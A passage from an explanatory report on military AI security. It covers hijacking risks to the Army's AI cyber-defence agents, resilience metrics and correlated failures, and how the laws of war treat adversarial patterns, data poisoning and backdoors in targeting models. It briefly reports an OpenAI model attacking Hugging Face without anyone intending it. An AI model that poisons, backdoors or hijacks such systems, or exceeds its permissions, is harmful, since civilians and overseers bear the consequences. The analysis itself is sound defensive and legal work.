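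### The US Army's Project Griffin

Project Griffin, a US Army pilot program, aims to build a group of AI agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to attacks faster than people can. It is meant for the Army's networks, while the NATO proposal is for isolated vehicles. The agents' possible actions include changing firewalls and fixing software flaws (SC Media, *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*, 2026).

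In August 2026, the Army requested proposals for AI cybersecurity agents that can tell real threats from false alarms and keep a complete record of what they do (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*). Administrators must be able to set how confident an agent has to be before it takes each level of action. They must also have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds and an "undo" function that reverses the agents' commands.

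Wayne Sok, an Army product manager for cyber defence, worried that vulnerable agents would leave the Army worse off: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." He called an OpenAI model's attack on the machine-learning company Hugging Face a "reality check" and pointed out that nobody had intended it. An enemy who hijacked a defensive agent could deliberately do more harm, because the agent would already have permission to change firewalls across the network.

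The safeguards the Army asked for address part of this problem. The kill switch helps only if someone notices the attack in time, and an intruder who controls the agent may be able to falsify the record. An administrator can undo a command but not its consequences. If an agent wrongly cuts off the drone's reports for ten minutes, restoring the connection won't bring back a convoy that has already crossed the bridge. Minimal permissions are a stronger protection because they limit the harm even if nobody notices the attack.

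In October, the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from over 100 submissions for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). There are no published results yet.

Army Cyber Command is also developing its own agents. They train in a sandbox, a closed test environment, before working on the Army's network, where people check their work and retrain them. Lawrence's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) quotes the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". Eubank said the command limits the agents' permissions and plans to add more gradually as they learn. But good behaviour so far doesn't show that an agent can resist hijacking, and an intruder who hijacked one could use any permissions the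 command had added.

### How to measure resilience

Resilience is how well a system keeps doing its job during an attack and recovers from it. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes the usual way to measure it:

R = total performance over the mission under attack / total performance over the same mission without an attack

Suppose a drone's mission lasts 60 minutes. If an attack reduces the drone to 40 percent of its normal performance for 10 minutes, and it then recovers fully, its average performance over the mission is (50 + 10 × 0.4)/60 = 0.90 of normal. If the operator instead switches it off for 20 minutes to remove the malware, the average is 40/60 = 0.67. By this measure, keeping a weakened drone running is better than switching it off for a period longer than the attack's effects would last.

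Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, tested recovery from a cyber attack on a simulated military vehicle connected to real electronic control units. They imitated malware that kept the engine's cooling fan running, which used about 50 horsepower and reduced the torque available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. Defensive software detected the abnormal engine temperature and reinstalled the fan controller's software, which took the controller offline for 20 seconds. In two runs with attacks at different times, the vehicle lost 10.76 and 11.42 percent of its fuel efficiency while the effects lasted. The similar results suggest that such a test is repeatable, but the researchers reported only two runs and used no actual malware.

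They also modelled how performance changes during an attack:

dF/dt = (1 − F)B − FM

Here F is performance as a share of normal, M is the strength of the malware and B is the strength of the recovery. In their version, only M acts until recovery begins, so F falls towards zero. After that, only B acts and F climbs back towards 1. Suppose malware with M = 0.1 per minute strikes 10 minutes into a 60-minute mission:

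| Case | Delay before recovery begins | B (per minute) | Lowest performance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system | 10 minutes | 0.2 | 37% | 0.89 |
| Stronger recovery | 10 minutes | 0.4 | 37% | 0.91 |
| Earlier detection | 5 minutes | 0.2 | 61% | 0.95 |

With these numbers, halving the delay helps more than doubling the strength of recovery. Other numbers could reverse this result, so developers need to test whether a new feature helps, as *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (2023) also points out.

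A single resilience score can mislead, however, because it also depends on the attacker's strength. In *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) point out that the same system scores lower against a stronger attack, and they suggest measuring performance relative to the attacker's effort instead of time. They also recommend measuring whether the mission succeeds rather than how well the equipment runs. In one military simulation they cite, an attack halved the systems' performance but had no significant effect on the mission.

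A drone with a higher score can be less useful if it fails at a critical time. One that scores 0.90 may have been nearly blind during the ten minutes when the convoy was crossing, while one that scores 0.67 may have been off only after the convoy was safe.

### When should the operator switch a system off?

The measure is also misleading if performance means the number of reports a drone sends, because a drone sending false reports at its normal rate would score a perfect 1. False reports should count as negative performance. If a minute of false reports does as much harm as a minute of true ones does good, ten minutes of false reports in an hour reduce the score to (50 − 10)/60 = 0.67, the same as switching the drone off for 20 minutes. If false reports do more harm than that, switching the drone off for 20 minutes is better.

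The operator usually doesn't know whether the drone is compromised. In the earlier example of a convoy approaching the bridge, the average loss was 7.2 points with an honest drone, 10 points without a drone and 13.6 points with a corrupted drone that the operator trusted. Let p be the probability that the drone is corrupted. Ignoring it is better when

7.2(1 − p) + 13.6p > 10

which is true when p is more than about 0.44. The operator therefore shouldn't discard the drone's reports at the first sign of trouble. But an enemy is more likely to corrupt the drone when it has an ambush ready, which makes the reports more dangerous to trust and lowers the threshold. The threshold is also lower for a weapon, since an unnecessary shutdown usually does less harm than a strike on the wrong target.

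An operator can isolate a suspect drone without shutting it down. The drone can stay in the air and its video can be saved for investigators, while the operator blocks its reports from the decision-support system. This is much easier if engineers have separated the drone's functions in advance. An operator can't switch off flight control in mid-air, so that function needs a trusted backup.

### Why backups fail together

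Suppose a main system and its backup each fail in 1 of every 100 missions. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every 10,000 missions. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a faulty update, both fail in about 11 of every 10,000. An enemy will look for such shared causes, so peacetime failure rates probably underestimate the danger.

Components that run identical software can all fail for the same reason. Kott, Thomas and colleagues give the example of network gateways that each slow down when traffic suddenly rises. This is sensible for one gateway, but if every gateway does it in an emergency, the whole network slows down when people need it most. They suggest running three different implementations and following the majority.

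Using different software helps, but the different programs may not fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, partly because people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Vision models from two companies may likewise make the same error if both companies trained them on the same mislabelled images.

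A backup decision-support system doesn't provide an independent check on the main one if both read the same database. Systems that look separate on a diagram may also share power supplies, login systems or maintenance laptops. Engineers can look for these connections by disabling or corrupting one component in an exercise and recording which checks fail with it. If corrupting the map database makes the drone's report, the ranking and the backup all show the bridge as clear, the army needs a check that doesn't use the database, such as a soldier with a radio near the bridge.

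## What do law and military rules say about attacks on AI systems and the harm that follows?

The law of armed conflict lets armies deceive each other. No treaty deals specifically with fooling or poisoning an AI system, so lawyers have to apply rules written for bombs, ambushes and camouflage. Those rules put the strictest duties to protect civilians on the side that carries out an attack, but lawyers disagree about which side that is when one army tricks another's weapon into firing at a farmhouse.

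### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the relevant rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, but customary law binds every state to the basic rules on attacks.

Distinction means that an army may aim only at enemy fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the commander expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. It is judged by what the commander could expect beforehand, not by how many people died. Precautions require planners to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, to choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if they discover a mistake.

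The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Other operations, such as moving troops, carry a lighter duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and the proportionality rule doesn't apply to them.

Cyber operations, like painting a pattern or altering a file, aren't violent in themselves, so many lawyers now judge them by their effects. On this view, an operation is an attack if the army carrying it out can reasonably expect it to kill, injure or cause physical damage. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that lawyers still dispute whether non-physical effects count as damage and whether data counts as an object.

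### A deception that draws fire onto a farmhouse

Suppose an army hides a missile launcher in a wood near a village, and its enemy sends drones that find and strike launchers without needing an operator's approval. The army has learned from a captured drone that a certain pattern makes the vision model misclassify other objects as launchers. It lays sheets with this pattern on the roofs of farm sheds. A drone strikes one of the sheds, and the explosion kills a family in the house beside it.

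On one reading, the sheets are a ruse, which the law permits, and the drone's owner carried out the attack. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, compares this to a bomb that misses because of misdirection. The side that dropped the bomb still carried out the attack. On the other reading, the army that laid the sheets used its enemy's weapon to attack the shed.

The choice determines what that army has to do beforehand. Suppose it covers 20 sheds and expects the drones to hit 5 of them. If one shed in four stands beside a house with four people inside, the army should expect to endanger

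5 × 1/4 × 4 = 5 people

If laying the sheets is an attack, the army must weigh that danger against the value of saving the launcher, and use sheds far from any house if it can. If laying them is only a ruse, the army doesn't have to weigh the two. It must still take constant care, so it may not use a deception that will obviously cause a weapon to attack wildly in a crowded street.

The drone's owner keeps its own duties on either reading, because one side's violation doesn't release the other from the law.

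### Who is responsible for the strike?

Under the *Oslo Manual* (2020), a guide by a group of legal experts, a hacker who takes over a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. Someone who only interferes with the weapon takes on an attacker's duties if they choose what it strikes, or if they intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee indiscriminate strikes, those duties stay with the weapon's owner. The experts concluded that when both sides are fighting for control, "responsibility may be impossible to attribute to either".

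William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, separates taking over a weapon from a "parry", which only turns its violence away from the intended target. Someone who parries doesn't take on an attacker's duties, because they are not trying to use the weapon as their own.

The farmhouse case doesn't fully fit either account. The army picked the sheds, which looks like choosing a target, but only to protect its launcher, which looks like a parry. Kwik mentions a similar case from the Second World War, in which false British intelligence reports, presumably meant to protect military sites, led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods in England by mistake.

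Kwik proposes a different test, which asks what harm the deceiver intended or could reasonably foresee:

| What the deceiver wants the enemy weapon to do | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|
| Hit the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| Hit civilians | Yes, and possibly a war crime |
| Hit anything except the deceiver's forces | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make more mistakes of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
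| Fail to detect the deceiver's forces | Usually not |

Under this test, the army with the sheets has carried out an attack, since it could foresee that some drones would fire near occupied houses. Kwik goes further than the *Oslo Manual* mainly because even a careful owner often can't detect an adversarial pattern before it works. If the owner alone had an attacker's duties, nobody who could protect the family would be obliged to.

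That is a good reason, but the test would be hard to apply. An army that deceives an enemy's model rarely sees the model's output, so it may have little idea where the weapon will fire. An army might also avoid testing its patterns so that it could later say it foresaw nothing. The word "reasonably" limits this excuse, though investigators would still have to establish what a careful army would have found out. Neither Kwik's test, which is one scholar's proposal, nor the *Oslo Manual* is binding.

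### Is it perfidy to fool a machine?

Hiding a truck from a drone is normally as lawful as putting a camouflage net over it. However, the label that the drone's AI model gives the truck may matter, because Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means gaining an enemy's trust by pretending to have legal protection, for example as a civilian or a Red Cross worker, and then betraying that trust.

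Soldiers might wear sunglasses with a pattern that makes a robot's vision model label them "civilian", and then ambush the robot. Kwik prefers the view that this isn't perfidy, because the ban concerns deceiving people and a machine only follows its programming. The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator reads the label and cancels a strike. Intent also matters, because many patterns only stop the model from reporting a soldier, and the wearer may not know which label the model will give instead.

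The purpose of the ban supports a broader reading. If soldiers regularly get themselves labelled as civilians, their enemy has a reason to stop trusting the label, and real civilians lose protection even if no person was watching the screen.

An army could also make an enemy drone detect dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of the army's headquarters, so that the drone calls off its attack. Kwik is inclined to think this isn't human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger, but accepts that lawyers could argue either way.

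### Poisoning data that civilians also use

Months may pass between the poisoning of training data and the resulting harm. Kwik argues that an army can't reasonably estimate civilian casualties if it doesn't know where or when its enemy will use the model. Poisoning is therefore less likely to count as an attack, although the duty of constant care still applies. A backdoor is more likely to count, because whoever planted it chooses when the trigger appears. The odd result is that an army may escape the rules on attacks if it damages a model in unpredictable ways, but has to follow them if it builds a precise backdoor.

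The risk to civilians grows when they use the same data. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argued for covert poisoning in an article for the Lieber Institute, but with conditions. Planners would poison models used for reconnaissance or targeting and avoid those that support civilian infrastructure. They would design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, and would need to expect a concrete military advantage. Under US law, covert action also requires the president's approval and notice to Congress.

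Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict doesn't bind such operations in peacetime but recommends following its principles as policy. Conti also concedes that a poisoned model could cause physical destruction, that the enemy might blame the United States for civilian deaths, and that the practice could erode trust in AI worldwide, but thinks national security justifies these risks.

The conditions conflict with some of the methods Conti recommends. A trigger can confine a backdoor to military situations, but Conti also favours small distortions that build up gradually, because they are harder to detect. Such distortions have no trigger, so they can affect every use of the model. A trigger also can't confine false information in a shared source. If an army marks a weak bridge as strong on a public map so that enemy lorries will cross it, ambulance crews will see the same entry. The approval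 procedure doesn't solve this problem, because permission under American law doesn't make an operation lawful under international law.

Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, Dutch officers who wrote the other Lieber Institute article, give an example of such spillover from malware. Two allied states use the same AI-driven program against a common enemy. It disables military systems, then spreads to civilian ones with severe consequences. One state considers this an attack and applies the rules on targets, proportionality and precautions, while its ally considers it an ordinary operation and doesn't. Pouw and Pijpers warn that this disagreement may encourage states to design harmful operations that stay just below the threshold of an attack.

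The law seems clearer on the false map entry than on the malware. An army that expects a bridge to collapse under lorries expects violence, even if data doesn't count as an object, so it should count harm to the ambulances when it judges proportionality. The law is much less settled if the false entry would only delay traffic.

### When an operator acts on corrupted advice

*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) describes a hypothetical pilot who attacks a convoy because the sensor drones flying with the aircraft identified the vehicles as military. The vehicles are actually carrying refugees. In this example the drones misinterpret the data, but an enemy could produce the same result by altering the drones' report.

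Such cases may leave a "responsibility gap", in which it seems unfair to blame a person for something they couldn't control and pointless to blame a machine. Walker-Munro and Assaad add that a pilot and the drones send information to each other, which makes it harder to establish who made a particular decision. They argue that liability should depend on the details of that exchange.

The law judges people on the information they had or should have obtained. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway as his army retreated. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind, and the tribunal considered how the situation had looked to him at the time. The same principle could protect a pilot who had a few seconds to decide and no other source of information, but it would offer much less protection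 if available video of the convoy showed families in the cars.

A commander usually has more time and knows more about the system, and may have read that a red team broke into it. The commander also decides how many targets each analyst must check and can require a second source that doesn't depend on the same database. If officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence before the Minab strike, as CNN's sources said, those warnings would weaken any claim that the mistake was reasonable.

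Additional Protocol I also requires states to review new weapons before using them. Kwik would more readily fault an army that recklessly approved a model trained on unsafe data than one that took every reasonable step and still missed a sophisticated backdoor. The owner's duty covers only deceptions that it could foresee and identify. That standard becomes stricter as research accumulates. After years of published experiments with roof patches, an army can hardly argue that they were unforeseeable, though it may still fail to recognise a new one.

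The treaty's duties fall on states and their forces, so a company's liability depends mostly on contracts and national law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over faulty designs. The defence applies only if the contractor built the equipment to government-approved specifications and warned the government of any dangers that it knew about but the government did not. A developer that found signs of poisoning in its training data and didn't tell the government could therefore lose this protection.

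Once an army discovers that a model is compromised, it can no longer call further errors honest mistakes. Kwik argues that an army that releases weapons with badly poisoned AI could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. A state may owe compensation for a violation even if no individual committed a crime.

### What current rules require

The rules on security, testing and human judgement differ greatly in legal force:

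| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Binds the states that joined it; its basic rules on attacks bind all states |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it or waive parts of it |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Binding US law |
| Senate committee's draft rules for 2027 | A proposal |
| NATO's AI strategy | A political commitment |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Not yet written |

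The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main American policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must check that a weapon works against adaptive enemies who use realistic countermeasures, and developers must reduce the chance that unauthorised people take control of it.

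The policy has treated enemy interference as a foreseeable cause of failure from the start. The original 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of unintended engagements. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the 2023 update left its core unchanged.

The directive determines which weapons need an extra review by senior officials but, as Lawfare points out, doesn't ban any type of weapon. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of that review for urgent military need. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

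"Appropriate" human judgement has no agreed definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that in 2016 American diplomats called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. In Tan's example, a commander sends a swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander is responsible if it then breaks the law. An enemy who spoofs the swarm's position or plants decoys nearby would make both questions harder to answer.

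In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so parts of the 2023 text may have changed. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order aims to speed up the adoption of AI while keeping systems "robust, steerable, controllable". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that enemies would cause incidents with autonomous weapons to make allies withdraw access to their bases, according to his office (2026). The farmhouse case shows how an enemy might do this without breaking into any system.

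The directive's biggest gap is that it covers weapons but not the decision-support systems that recommend targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A compromised target ranking would then receive the same kind of scrutiny as a compromised drone.

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, covers AI security more broadly. Section 1512 requires a Pentagon-wide policy on securing AI systems against threats such as model tampering and prompt injection. Section 1513 requires a security framework for the Pentagon's AI suppliers, which the Pentagon is to apply through its procurement rules. These duties bind the Pentagon directly, but a supplier has to meet the framework's requirements only once they are in its contract.

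The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. These records could help investigators tell an operator's mistake from an intruder's change after a strike based on corrupted data. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, would have to check that systems work against enemies that adapt, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

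The Arms Control Association reports that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. The text still needed final approval.

### NATO and the United Nations

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Its principles call for lawful use, human accountability and security testing throughout a system's life. Users should also be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Members have made a political commitment to these principles, but a civilian harmed by a compromised system couldn't sue under them. Most members have joined Additional Protocol I, whose duty to review new weapons binds them more firmly than the strategy does.

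States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019, they endorsed nonbinding guiding principles under which states should consider protection against hacking and data spoofing when they develop or buy such weapons. Tan blames the slow progress partly on disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted making them binding.

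The decision creates no new duties yet. Even a binding text might not cover systems like Maven if it applies only to weapons that engage targets without a person's approval. It would then not cover a case in which an enemy corrupts a target list and an officer approves it, and responsibility would still depend on the older law on attacks and precautions.
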